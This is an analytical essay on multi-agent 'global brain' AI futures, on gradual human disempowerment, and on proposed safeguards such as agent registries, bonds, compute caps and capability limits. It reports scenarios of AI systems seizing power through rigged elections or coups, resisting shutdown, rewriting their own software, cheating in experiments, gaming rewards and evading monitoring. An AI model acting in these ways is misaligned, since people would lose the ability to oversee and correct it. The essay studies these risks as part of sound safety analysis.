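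Bratton and colleagues keep more of the older vision, with people learning to "live within" a network of agents, but their forecast is more cautious than Goertzel's.

The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), doubts that coordination will achieve very much. He argues that in existing experiments, adding agents mostly makes work faster, while the gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop altogether. That fits the mathematics of shared errors. But he admits that the data are limited, and agents trained to cooperate may do better than those tested. If he is right, the emergence claim is less convincing, because the next major advance would come from better individual models rather than larger networks.

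Genewein and his colleagues avoid giving a date for superintelligence, so their forecast will be harder to check than Goertzel's. Their estimates of computing and cost are easier to check, and by 2036 it should be clear whether $1,000 buys what $1 billion buys now. They encourage readers of *From AGI to ASI* to ask an AI assistant how well the paper's arguments have held up.

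## How people could lose influence inside the network

In current forecasts, people become a shrinking part of the network. They could still keep control, as a few owners can control a large factory, but several researchers have described how people could lose it even if the machines never rebel. Nobody has observed these scenarios, so how convincing each one is depends on its assumptions.

### Why safe agents can make an unsafe group

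In December 2025, five Google DeepMind researchers, including Nenad Tomašev, proposed the patchwork AGI hypothesis, which holds that general intelligence may first appear in a group of cooperating AI agents. According to *Учёные Google DeepMind предложили готовить защиту от коллективного сверхинтеллекта*, they find this plausible for two reasons. Specialised agents can divide up a problem, exchange results and catch one another's mistakes, so the group can solve problems that no member could solve alone. A group can also be cheaper than one general model, because users can give each task to the cheapest system able to do it.

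Shared protocols such as MCP and Agent2Agent already let agents find tools and send one another requests, so a patchwork AGI could form without anyone deciding to build it. *The gathering swarm* (2025), a post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, warns that it could develop gradually, which would make it hard to detect. A patchwork would also have no release date, so companies couldn't test it before release the way they can test a single model.

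The DeepMind researchers admit that there is no convincing evidence yet of a group with the breadth and adaptability of general intelligence. The rapid progress of individual models also makes the hypothesis less likely, since a group of specialists would have to reach general intelligence before a single model does. But groups of agents can be dangerous whether a group or a single model reaches it first.

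Suppose a company lets each of its 1,000 AI purchasing agents spend up to $1,000 without asking anyone. They all read the same report of a coming shortage, and each spends the full $1,000 on the same part. The company has spent $1 million without any person's approval, although every agent kept to its limit. Economists have found a similar problem in simulations, where pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages. Bariach and Law (2026) conclude in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that building well-behaved models one at a time isn't enough, because safety also depends on the world the agents share.

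### A part that outgrows the rest

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a world in which several powers have superhuman machines and none dominates. He warned that a "second transition", another technological leap, could give one power a decisive advantage over the rest and let it establish a "singleton", his term for a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level. In his example of such a transition, software copies of human brains do the research that leads to a self-improving AI.

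Something similar could happen inside a global brain. Raising and training a person takes about twenty years, while copying an AI agent takes minutes. A part of the network that could operate without people could therefore grow much faster than the parts that still included them.

Suppose that an all-machine part of the world economy starts at 1 percent of the total and grows by 30 percent a year, while the rest grows by 3 percent. The machine part would make up just over half the economy after 20 years and 99 percent after 40. The rest would have more than tripled in those 40 years (1.03⁴⁰ ≈ 3.3), so people could be richer than ever while holding less than 1 percent of the total.

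Those growth rates are an assumption, and the machine part could hardly sustain its rate for 40 years, because it would grow to about 36,000 times its original size. Long before then, it would probably run short of land, energy and metal and begin to compete with people for them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites the blogger Scott Alexander's idea of an "ascended economy", which grows without serving anyone. Bostrom called a world like this a "Disneyland with no children". In such an economy, a mining company might sell metal to a robot maker, which sells robots back to it. Software runs both firms, and both keep growing. Economic statistics would record a boom because they count every purchase, whoever makes it.

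The owners of the two companies can demand a share of the profits, but competition favours companies that pay their owners less. If a company earns 30 percent a year and reinvests all of it, after 20 years it will be about five times as large as a rival that started at the same size but paid a third of its earnings to shareholders ((1.3 / 1.2)²⁰ ≈ 5). Shareholders can still insist on being paid as long as courts enforce their rights, so the scenario also requires the state to fail in some way.

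### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues try to explain how that could happen. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems in line openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also indirectly, because the systems need human labour and thought.
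3. As AI takes over the labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that harm people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another. Money buys political influence, for example, which changes the rules for making money.
6. If they all drift away from human interests together, people will lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and perhaps eventually to keep themselves alive.

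Supporters of a global brain can argue that a network that needs people can't harm them without harming itself. Kulveit and colleagues start from the same premise and ask what happens as the network needs people less.

A state needs people for their labour, their taxes and their consent. A strike by nurses or train drivers gets attention because the country can't run without them. A government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated. Consent matters because somebody has to carry out orders. In August 1991, hard-line Soviet officials tried to seize power, but elite troops refused to storm the parliament building in Moscow, and the coup collapsed within three days. Armed machines would carry out an order like that unless someone had built them to refuse it.

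Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and has little need to tax its citizens. Many such governments give people hardly any say, though some pay them generously. Norway, an important exception, was already a settled democracy when it found oil in the 1960s and has remained one. So a state that stops depending on its citizens' taxes can still serve them, at least if it already has strong democratic institutions.

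### One city, step by step

In a hypothetical city of 500,000 people, the government employs 10,000 staff and spends $1 billion a year. Residents pay $900 million of this in taxes, and ten data centres pay the rest.

The city first uses AI to answer letters and process building permits. Waiting times fall from weeks to minutes, and staff check the results. This goes well, so the city stops replacing people who retire, and after fifteen years only 2,000 staff remain. A strike can no longer close city hall, and fewer officials are left who might refuse to send an unfair eviction notice or might tell a journalist about it.

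Meanwhile, the data centres expand. The city's budget doubles to $2 billion, the data centres now pay $1.6 billion of it, and the council cuts residents' taxes by more than half. The cut is popular, but it leaves the city more dependent on the data centres' taxes and less on the residents'. At the start, losing one data centre would have cost the city $10 million a year, as much as losing about 5,600 residents. Now it would cost $160 million a year, as much as losing 200,000.

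Council members used to rely on staff, public meetings and angry phone calls to learn what residents wanted. An AI system now predicts how residents would react to each proposal and sends the council a summary. The predictions are usually right, so fewer people bother to attend meetings.

Then the city has a very dry summer. The data centres need water for cooling, and the city's planning system recommends rationing water for homes. The council can legally reject this advice, but it approves the rationing. If two data centres left, the city would lose $320 million a year, almost as much as all its residents pay, and few of the remaining staff know how to run the water system by hand.

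No AI system disobeyed anyone, and residents welcomed nearly every change at the time. They still vote, but whoever wins faces the same budget. Reversing the changes would also be difficult, because a city that rehired its clerks and raised taxes would lose business to its neighbours.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of wealth and influence falls though they may still live well, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer get what they need. The city's residents lost much of their say during the good years, while their well-being improved. The drought then threatened that well-being.

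The example makes some convenient assumptions. Real data centres are expensive to move, so a determined council could tax them heavily even if their owners threatened to leave. National governments also protect residents from their own councils. For the scenario to happen nationally, most governments would have to give in to the same pressures, which is possible but requires many failures in a row.

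### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the scenario leaves out resistance. He criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who describes how many smaller harms from AI could add up to a collapse of society. He says that in both accounts feedback only makes things worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door, which people can decide not to walk through.

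Jedlička also thinks that people's beliefs about AI may matter as much as what AI does. When customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. In the same way, fear of losing control could cause strikes, bans and new political movements well before machines can take over. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

Jedlička is right that the residents would be unlikely to accept fifteen years of this without protest. But they can resist most effectively at the start, when the city needs 10,000 workers and their taxes. At that stage they have little reason to resist, because they see shorter queues and lower bills. By the time of the drought, they have a good reason to strike but little labor or tax left to withhold. Jedlička's alternative isn't very comforting either, because he expects major social conflict.

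*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique of the paper, suggests that people could deal with the problems as they emerge. This works when people can see a problem and still reverse it, as with a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but less well for a slow loss of bargaining power that comes with a tax cut.

The same critique estimates that disempowerment of this kind is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The figure is only a guess, but concentrated power does seem to explain much of what could go wrong more simply. If the city's AI systems obey the data centres' owners, a few people have gained the influence that residents lost. Residents would be no better off, but they would know whom to tax, sue or vote against.

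Retired people are also hard for the theory to explain. They do little paid work, yet in most rich democracies they receive a large share of public spending, because they vote and the law protects their pensions. Formal rights can therefore protect people whose labour nobody needs. The precedent is weaker than it looks, though, because pensioners' children still work and pay taxes, and most workers expect to become pensioners themselves.

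Some critics ask why people who own companies and elect governments would let themselves lose control of them, especially if honest AI advisers told them what was happening. Defenders of the scenario reply that formal power can become ceremonial. The British government does many things in the king's name, but he doesn't decide what they are. A council that approves every recommendation because it can't evaluate any of them is in much the same position.

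Giving everyone a personal AI representative might help. In the city, residents' agents could have studied the budget and warned them years before the drought. But *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* points out that companies and states would have representatives too, and could spend far more on computing. A resident's agent would then argue against a more capable agent working for the data centres. Residents would still be better off than if they faced that agent alone, but this wouldn't restore the balance of influence.

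A more radical objection is that losing control might be good for people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that human decision-makers are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so refusing to hand decisions to a well-aligned AI could be a serious mistake. Handing over decisions may help people survive and live well, but they would keep their say over the future only if they could take the decisions back. In *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi opposes a permanent handover but expects very strong pressure towards one, because the known alternatives look even worse once a superintelligence exists.

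### Powers that check one another

Evans and colleagues give a reason to think that better institutions could prevent much of this. Under their "institutional alignment", safety would depend less on each agent's character than on the roles agents fill. They compare this to a courtroom, which works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. An AI auditor, for example, might have the right to read a company's accounts but not to trade its shares.

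AI systems in different parts of government would also check one another. For example, a court's AI might examine whether the executive branch's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. Evans and colleagues say that without such systems, regulators would have to rely on business graduates with spreadsheets to oversee traders who use AI.

This would help against fraud and abuse, but it doesn't solve the city's problem. Separating powers prevents one branch from taking over the others, but it protects people only if they hold one of the powers. No branch took over in the city, and the council, the planning system and the data centres could all have checked one another perfectly while relying less on residents each year.

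The courtroom comparison also supports reserving some roles for people, if human influence is part of the purpose. A defendant's right to a jury is a right to be judged by other people, and a panel of more accurate machines would not satisfy it. Evans and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the comparison, writing that an agent's identity matters less than its ability to fill its role.

### Rules for markets of agents

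The DeepMind researchers want rules for the markets in which agents trade. Each agent would have a cryptographic identifier linked to a legally responsible owner, and its important actions would leave a record. Other agents could check its reputation before dealing with it. An agent would deposit a bond before taking on a risky task and lose it if an independent overseer found that the agent had been malicious or negligent.

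Suppose an owner can gain $1,000 each time an agent cheats, and inspectors catch one cheat in 20. The owner then gains an average of $20,000 for each bond lost, so the bond must be more than $20,000 to deter cheating. Such a bond could work well against ordinary fraud, but no owner could post one large enough to cover the collapse of a country's food supply.

The researchers also propose fees for harm to others, such as filling a shared database with useless material. Safety checks take time and money, so competition would otherwise favour agents that skip them. Certificates could help safer agents charge more. For liability, the researchers draw on company law, which lets a court hold a firm responsible without proving which employee was at fault. Liability is harder to assign for a group of agents because the model's developer, the operator, the agent's owner and the organisation that brought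 the agents together may all be different.

*Institutional AI* (2026) builds on this proposal with a "governance graph" that sets out the norms agents must follow. These norms would apply while agents are working, across a network that includes people.

Agents may help to enforce such rules. The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* describes another DeepMind experiment, in which 100 agents worked on mathematics. Some found a way to cheat and shared it, while others audited the false proofs, warned their peers and organised boycotts. The researchers recommend penalties that increase with repeated offences and rules that the agents help to make. However, both the cheating and the resistance arose without human intervention, so the honest agents might not win next time.

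The 2025 DeepMind proposal had four layers: market rules, safety standards for each agent, monitoring and regulation. The Russian report on it groups the measures under detection, containment and accountability, but the main ideas are the same. Both include technical measures to monitor and contain agents, such as automatic halts when a group of agents behaves suspiciously.

Most of these remedies exist for people and companies but not yet for large networks of agents.

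| Remedy | What exists | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Powers that check one another | Courts, parliaments and auditors run by people | AI systems in each branch that audit the others |
| Identity | Cryptographic keys for websites and software | Identifiers linking every agent to a legal owner |
| Reputation | Ratings of online sellers | Shared records of agents' conduct |
| Bonds and fees | Deposits and pollution taxes | Equivalents for trade between agents |
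| Liability | Law on contracts, negligence and faulty products | Rules for harm by groups of agents with many owners |
| Roles reserved for people | Some individual rules, such as X's policy that only people rate notes | Similar rules across governments and economies |

Identity is the most urgent gap because reputation, bonds and liability all depend on knowing which agent did what, and for whom. The DeepMind researchers acknowledge that the infrastructure for this doesn't exist at the required scale. Agents' identifiers can be copied or forged, and monitoring every interaction might cost too much.

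Somebody would also have to run the register of agents, and they could shut a rival out of the market by deleting its entry. The researchers recognise that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, might take over this machinery and use it against others. Like central control over the copying of agents, a register is hard to reconcile with a global brain that no one controls.

Kulveit and colleagues propose remedies that address human influence more directly. They want researchers to measure how much influence people still have, and governments to tax income from AI, limit its role in important decisions and strengthen democratic processes. In the city, a charter could have reserved part of the tax revenue from the data centres for residents, required a referendum before any rationing of household water, and kept enough trained staff to run the water system by hand. None of this needs new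 technology. The charter would have been fairly easy to pass while residents still paid nine-tenths of the budget, but by the summer of the drought the council would have had to negotiate it with the data centres' operators.

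## What critics propose instead

A charter might keep one city's residents in control of their water, but supporters of the global brain want to protect the whole species over the long run. Critics have also proposed safeguards on that scale. If any one of them could work without a global brain, the claim that a global brain is necessary is false.

Whether a plan does without a global brain depends on how strictly people define the term. Every plan below involves people and computers working together to some extent, as any weather service or tax office does. Such cooperation is too common to count as a global brain, so the claim that one is necessary is only worth disputing if "global brain" means Heylighen's planetary network.

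Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, sorted the proposals by how many AI systems each would leave in the world. (This is Alexey Turchin, not the Valentin Turchin of the metasystem transition.) A local solution makes one AI safe, while a global solution ensures that no AI anywhere is dangerous. A company that aligned its own model perfectly would have only a local solution, because a careless rival could still cause a disaster. The four groups of global solutions are no advanced AI, one AI that prevents others, a network of AIs that police one another, and humans inside the AI.

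In this scheme, the global brain is one of several ways to build an "AI-medium", a system whose intelligence comes from its members' interactions, as in a market or science. Turchin and colleagues report the worry that one agent inside such a system could outgrow the rest, as in Bostrom's second transition.

They also rank outcomes on five levels, from a single surviving human, perhaps in a "zoo", up to "infinite good". The scale measures survival and well-being but not whether people have a say, so a world in which a kind machine decided everything could reach the top level.

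### One superintelligence in charge

In the simplest plan, the first superintelligence has good goals and stops anyone from building a dangerous second one. It would then be what Bostrom calls a singleton. A democratic world government would also be a singleton, and so would a global brain that acted as a single agent.

Turchin and colleagues write that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-safety organisation, planned in the 2000s to build the first "Friendly AI" itself. They describe several ways such an AI could gain power. In a scenario by the physicist Max Tegmark, it earns a fortune and then rigs elections or stages coups. It might also gain power peacefully, by negotiating so well that every government wanted its services. The researcher Daniel Dewey distinguishes a proactive AI, which attacks rival projects before they succeed, from a reactive one, which only limits the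 damage they can do.

Even announcing such a plan could be dangerous. If an American AI shut down a Chinese laboratory, China could treat this as an act of war, and might strike first if it saw the attack coming. Supporters can reply that the leading countries could build the machine together, as European countries built the physics laboratory CERN. Building it together would remove the motive for a first strike only if rivals trusted one another with such a powerful technology.

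The machine's goals would also have to be almost exactly right. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) points out that a machine told to satisfy people's preferences might alter their brains so that they wanted only what was easy to provide. It also describes an example by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which designers give a machine every human value except novelty, and it fills a solar system with minds that have the same wonderful experience over and over. Sotala and Yampolskiy think the best long-term hope is a machine that learns human values instead of following a list. Such a machine could correct some of its designers' omissions, but if it learned the wrong values after taking over the world, no other power could stop it.

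A single superintelligence would learn about people from what they had written and done. It might not need them after that, so this plan relies on collective human-machine intelligence only at the start. If alignment succeeded, the machine could keep people alive and well without a global brain, so the claim that a global brain is necessary would be false for survival and well-being. People would have a say only if the machine left important decisions to them and accepted the results.

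### The quarrel over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 executives at the leading AI companies argued publicly about whether people should hand over such decisions at all. On November 25 Axios reported that some Anthropic employees associated with the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believed that people will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* summarises the story.

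A serious argument for this view is that if machines become far more capable than people, a long struggle for control could be more dangerous than a handover people have prepared for. People who insist on making every decision may also cause deaths that a better decision-maker would prevent.

Other companies' leaders rejected the idea without naming Anthropic. As The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports, Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that offering a cure for cancer in exchange for all "agency and control and voice in the future" was a terrible sales pitch.

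Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he wrote that supporters of autocracy have promised faster and better decisions for thousands of years. He argued that even if they were right, people should not give up self-determination for efficiency, and that the same argument applies "word for word" to government by AI. He distinguished government by AI from letting AI drive a car or design a drug. According to Newsweek, Axios stood by its report.

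The Straits Times mentions two earlier remarks by Amodei that critics could cite. In late 2024 he predicted AI systems "will be the leaders" and give orders to people. In February 2026 he said people would want AI to take over where lives and safety were at stake. But the first remark was a forecast, not a wish, and the second is compatible with his distinction between tasks and government.

That distinction is clear for driving a car but less so for much public work. An AI that schedules a hospital's operations is doing a task, but it is also deciding who waits in pain. A government could hand over thousands of such tasks and keep all its formal powers, yet have few real choices left. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* reports Amodei's view that governments, companies, society and individuals should share decisions about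 AI's autonomy, depending on the use. This is sensible, but it leaves unclear who would notice if the delegated tasks together amounted to governing.

Both sides also have commercial interests. Amodei complained that rivals praise human agency while selling much the same automation as Anthropic. Anthropic told investors that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the contributions to its code in September. Competitors worry that talk of ceding control will turn politicians against the industry.

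If people's right to govern themselves doesn't depend on governing well, as Amodei's argument about autocracy implies, a wise and benevolent singleton would still wrong them by taking over. So would a global brain in which AI agents outvoted people, however good its decisions were.

### A nanny while people think

Goertzel, who helped found the Global Brain Group, has also proposed a temporary guardian, an "AI Nanny" whose goal would be "keeping things on the planet under control while we figure out" how to create superintelligence safely. It would be somewhat more intelligent than a person, with an explicit set of goals, access to worldwide surveillance and command of a huge force of robots.

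The AI-safety researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making the Nanny safe would require solving almost all the problems of making a self-improving AI safe. For example, a Nanny told to prevent dangerous AI research would have to judge whether a university course counts as dangerous. If engineers planned to switch it off for repairs, it must not treat them as a threat to its mission. If smugglers of computer chips outwitted it, it must not rewrite its own software to catch them.

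Turchin and colleagues agree that this objection applies to a very intelligent Nanny, but they describe weaker versions that might avoid it. The weakest is a surveillance system with little intelligence that enforces a ban on self-improving AI. A stronger one would draw on a large store of knowledge and ready-made solutions instead of working out new ones. A third would be a police force of many narrow AIs. They hope for a "Goldilocks" level of intelligence, high enough for the Nanny to control research but low enough for people to control it.

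No one knows whether this level exists. It would also change over time, since the Nanny would need to be more capable to find better-hidden laboratories. Two of the suggested safety measures also conflict. Building the Nanny from opaque neural networks might make it hard for the Nanny to improve itself, but would also make it hard for people to check what it was doing.

Politics may be a bigger obstacle than design. The Nanny needs power over every country, so it would have to take that power or get it from something close to a world government. Turchin and colleagues think governments might agree after a frightening accident, such as an AI-driven computer virus that wrecked infrastructure in many countries. Even then, somebody would have to decide when people had worked out enough to end the plan, and make a system with all the cameras and robots give up its power.

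Goertzel's Nanny could be a single machine, but his plan depends on people using the time it gives them well. They would certainly use AI to help them think, but a few thousand researchers with good software could do this work without amounting to a global brain. The proposal raises another problem for the claim that a global brain is necessary. If a global brain would reliably protect people, it is unclear why they would need a nanny until it arrived.

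### Aguirre's closed gates

People could also decide not to build superintelligence. In *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre defines AGI as a system that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once. Each property is manageable alone. A chess program has superhuman intelligence but can only play chess, and a chatbot can discuss almost anything but waits for a person to ask. Aguirre fears the combination because it would let machines replace people altogether. He thinks even well-aligned machines of this kind would control the future, and might or might not treat people well.

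He wants governments to "close the gates" to such systems with four measures:

1. Companies would measure and report the computing they use to train and run AI.
2. Law would cap that computing, and security features built into AI chips would help to enforce the caps.
3. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would be strictly liable for harm, meaning that a victim would not have to prove negligence.
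4. Regulators would demand the strongest safety guarantees for the most dangerous systems and much less for narrow ones.

Only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips, so inspectors would know where to start. Developers could keep building "Tool AI", which is powerful but lacks at least one of the three properties. Aguirre accepts that people might one day choose to build something more like a wise benefactor, but he thinks humanity as a whole should make that decision deliberately.

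Turchin and colleagues reject such plans as unethical and ineffective. They think a ban would sacrifice enormous benefits, that only a powerful world authority could enforce it, and that it would mainly help bad actors. Aguirre responds to the first objection that tools can provide most of the benefits, including new medicines. If he is right, people would lose little from delaying AGI. If a cure does require AGI, patients will die waiting for it, and he would have to argue that the danger to everyone else justifies this.

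His reply about enforcement is stronger for the next few years than for the long run, because developers keep finding ways to do more with the computing the caps allow. Genewein and his colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone triple effective computing each year. At that rate, a cap left unchanged for five years would permit 243 times (3⁵) as much effective computing as it did at first.

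Such a number can quickly become outdated. In 2023 a US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations, a level meant to cover only much larger future models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 needed less than that, and many needed far less. Governments would have to keep lowering the caps, perhaps until they affected ordinary businesses. Liability would help here because it depends on what a system can do, not on how much computing went into it.

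Aguirre relies on people and machines thinking together more than his title suggests. He expects AI tools to improve democratic debate, help build better institutions and help people govern AI. But in the network he describes, governments remain in charge and the tools have no goals of their own. He would protect people by keeping the machines less capable than they could be, whereas Heylighen expects a network that grows more intelligent to protect them.

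### Limits that move

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a way to slow AI development without stopping it. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* explains that they fear even a perfectly aligned AI could slip out of control if it became too intelligent for people to understand. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. The limits would rise as safety techniques improved and as people became more capable.

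That last condition needs a definition. If it counts what people can do with AI's help, each better model makes people more capable and so raises the limit on the next one, which means the limit could never stop anything. To work, the limit would have to depend on what people can understand and check for themselves, possibly with help from weaker models they have good reason to trust.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by combining other tests with perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next token of text. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the logarithm of perplexity, known as the loss, for several models. The loss is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has now fallen below 0.8. If the logarithms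 are natural, as is usual, these figures correspond to typical probabilities of about 37, 40 and 45 percent (*e* to the power of minus the loss). Pachocki argues that whole new abilities, from fluent conversation to advanced mathematics, appeared with these seemingly small drops in loss.

Mint's *Explained* lists several weaknesses in the measure that Pachocki admits. Companies test their models on different data, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Perplexity doesn't measure any task that people care about. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, and near it a tiny improvement might represent a big jump in intelligence. The measure also misses gains from later training, such as learning to reason step by step.

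Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, concentrated on that last weakness when he replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and agreed that people must prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. But he showed that models with the same loss can differ greatly in ability. IT之家 gives the numbers, using an index that combines many capability tests:

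| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against any loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. This is because reinforcement learning, the later stage of training which rewards a model for good results, can add a great deal of ability without changing the loss. Kaplan therefore worries that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to seek a high score by any means. Companies could also learn to manipulate the loss measurement.

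He would rather combine several checks, including capability tests after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors who work inside the company. He would also track how much AI speeds up research and make companies wait before using a new model to build its successor. This mixture would be harder to game than a single number, but it would also give companies more to argue about when test results conflict on whether to proceed. OpenAI's proposal already allowed for other tests, so the two sides are closer than the dispute over perplexity suggests.

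The proposals differ more on who should have the power to stop a company. Altman and Brockman envisage standards that the laboratories agree on, but Diario TI notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Amodei wants a law under which public agencies or licensed testers could block a model. It would also require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company used a much more capable model to help develop the next one. The law looks like the better safeguard, because a company that is losing a race has a strong reason to leave a voluntary agreement.

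All these plans to limit AI face the objection that whoever slows down will be overtaken. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* offers a partial answer. It estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back new models for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have nothing new to copy meanwhile, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing would shrink America's lead more, though probably not eliminate it.

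So one country could probably slow down for a while without an agreement, but a gap of about a year isn't a long-run safeguard. Limits lasting decades would have to bind China and every other country that could afford the computing.

Like Aguirre's tools, moving limits depend on people and machines working together. People could hardly supervise the newest models without help, and Kaplan expects them to use other AI systems as monitors, which would become more capable as the models do. This arrangement could work inside a few companies and regulators, without a network of all people and machines.

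### Many AIs instead of one

Some critics accept superhuman abilities but want to divide them among many systems. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed Comprehensive AI Services, in which many narrow tools would each be superhuman at one job. One service might design a drug, another test it for side effects and a third plan the factory. People would decide what to ask for, and no system would pursue goals of its own. Turchin and colleagues give Google's search, email and file storage as a primitive example of such services.

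The writer Gwern had already argued that tools tend to turn into agents because agents are more efficient. A travel tool that lists flights leaves its user to book one, rebook after a cancellation and claim the refund. An agent does all of this, so customers prefer it. Events since 2019 have supported this argument, as companies that first sold chatbots now sell agents that work alone for hours.

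Drexler's supporters can answer that an agent is much less dangerous if its job, budget and permissions are all small. A booking agent that can spend $500 and stops working on Friday is more like a tool than a governing power. Aguirre's strict liability would also make highly autonomous systems more expensive to sell. These measures would slow the move towards general agents, but only where governments applied them.

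Drexler's plan is the alternative closest to a global brain. It spreads intelligence over many people and services, and nobody plans the whole. The main difference is that the network as a whole has no goals. His plan supports the necessity claim if the claim means only that superhuman abilities should remain distributed among people and their tools, but is a direct rival to it if the claim means that the network must become one intelligent system.

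Another option is many independent AIs, each with its own goals, that keep one another in check. Turchin and colleagues compare them to an immune system, because together they would be more intelligent than any one that went rogue. Their values would also differ, so a mistake in one AI's goals would not decide the future. Elon Musk and the other founders of OpenAI had something like this in mind in 2015, when they wanted AI to be distributed as widely as was safe.

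Bostrom argued that openness could speed up dangerous research, and that a race is riskier when more teams take part. More AIs also means more chances for one to go wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 powerful AIs, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of trying something that could kill everyone, and the others stop 99 percent of attempts. One attempt would then succeed every thousand years on average, which makes the risk over a century about 9.5 percent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). With 10,000 AIs and the same 99 percent success rate, the risk rises to 63 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The larger group would have to stop 99.9 percent of attempts to keep the risk at 9.5 percent.

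More AIs might well stop attacks better, since more would be watching. This argument fails if the AIs share blind spots, as copies of a few models do, or if attack is easier than defence. For example, a rogue AI that released an engineered virus would need to succeed only once. Turchin and colleagues reply that many AIs could watch one another closely enough to catch preparations for such an attack early.

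The AIs in this plan may also keep the peace among themselves without doing anything for people, a gap that institutional alignment shares. If no people take part, the plan relies on a collective intelligence made up only of machines.

### The same law for people and machines

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people worry too much about what AI will value. He points out that older and younger generations have always disagreed about values yet live together under shared laws. As Sotala and Yampolskiy describe it, he proposes creating a legal system that both people and AI have reason to uphold. If AIs usually get what they want by trading, people need them only to obey the law and respect property.

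Humanity could then retire, living on what it owns after machines have taken over the work. People could keep their property just as older people keep their savings after they stop working, although younger people could in principle join together and take them. Even if people kept just 1 percent of an economy that had grown a thousandfold, they would have ten times as much as all of humanity has today.

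Sotala and Yampolskiy reply with the example of Britain's working horses, whose number peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and had fallen below two million by 1924 as engines replaced them. There was always some wage at which a horse was worth employing, but that wage no longer covered the cost of feed. So two parties can gain from trade without both earning enough to live on.

The comparison with horses works against anyone who expects people to survive on wages, but it doesn't address Hanson's main point that people would live on property. Horses owned nothing, so they couldn't profit from the cars that replaced them.

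Another objection, harder to answer, is that clever machines could ruin people without breaking the law, by selling them addictive products or talking them into bad deals. Someone who lost 5 percent of their remaining wealth in each of a hundred voluntary trades would end up with less than 1 percent of it (0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006). Courts can protect people by cancelling unfair contracts, and parents already put money in trusts that their children can't spend all at once. But a rule that prevented every such loss would have to restrict what people may do with their own property, which would reduce their say in their own lives.

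The law also needs enforcers. Once some AIs were much more powerful than people, human police could not restrain them. Other AIs would have to do it, and people would need to trust those AIs. Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that Hanson's plan depends on first learning how to build safe AGI. The plan also requires slow change, since a small group of AIs that gained power in a few months could ignore the courts.

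A supporter might reply that machines would enforce the law out of self-interest. If they depended on property rights to keep the peace among themselves, robbing people would set a precedent that threatened them all. This gives people some protection, but the law can protect one group's property and not another's when everyone can tell the groups apart. The United States protected settlers' property while taking land from Native Americans, and the settlers did not conclude that their own farms were at risk.

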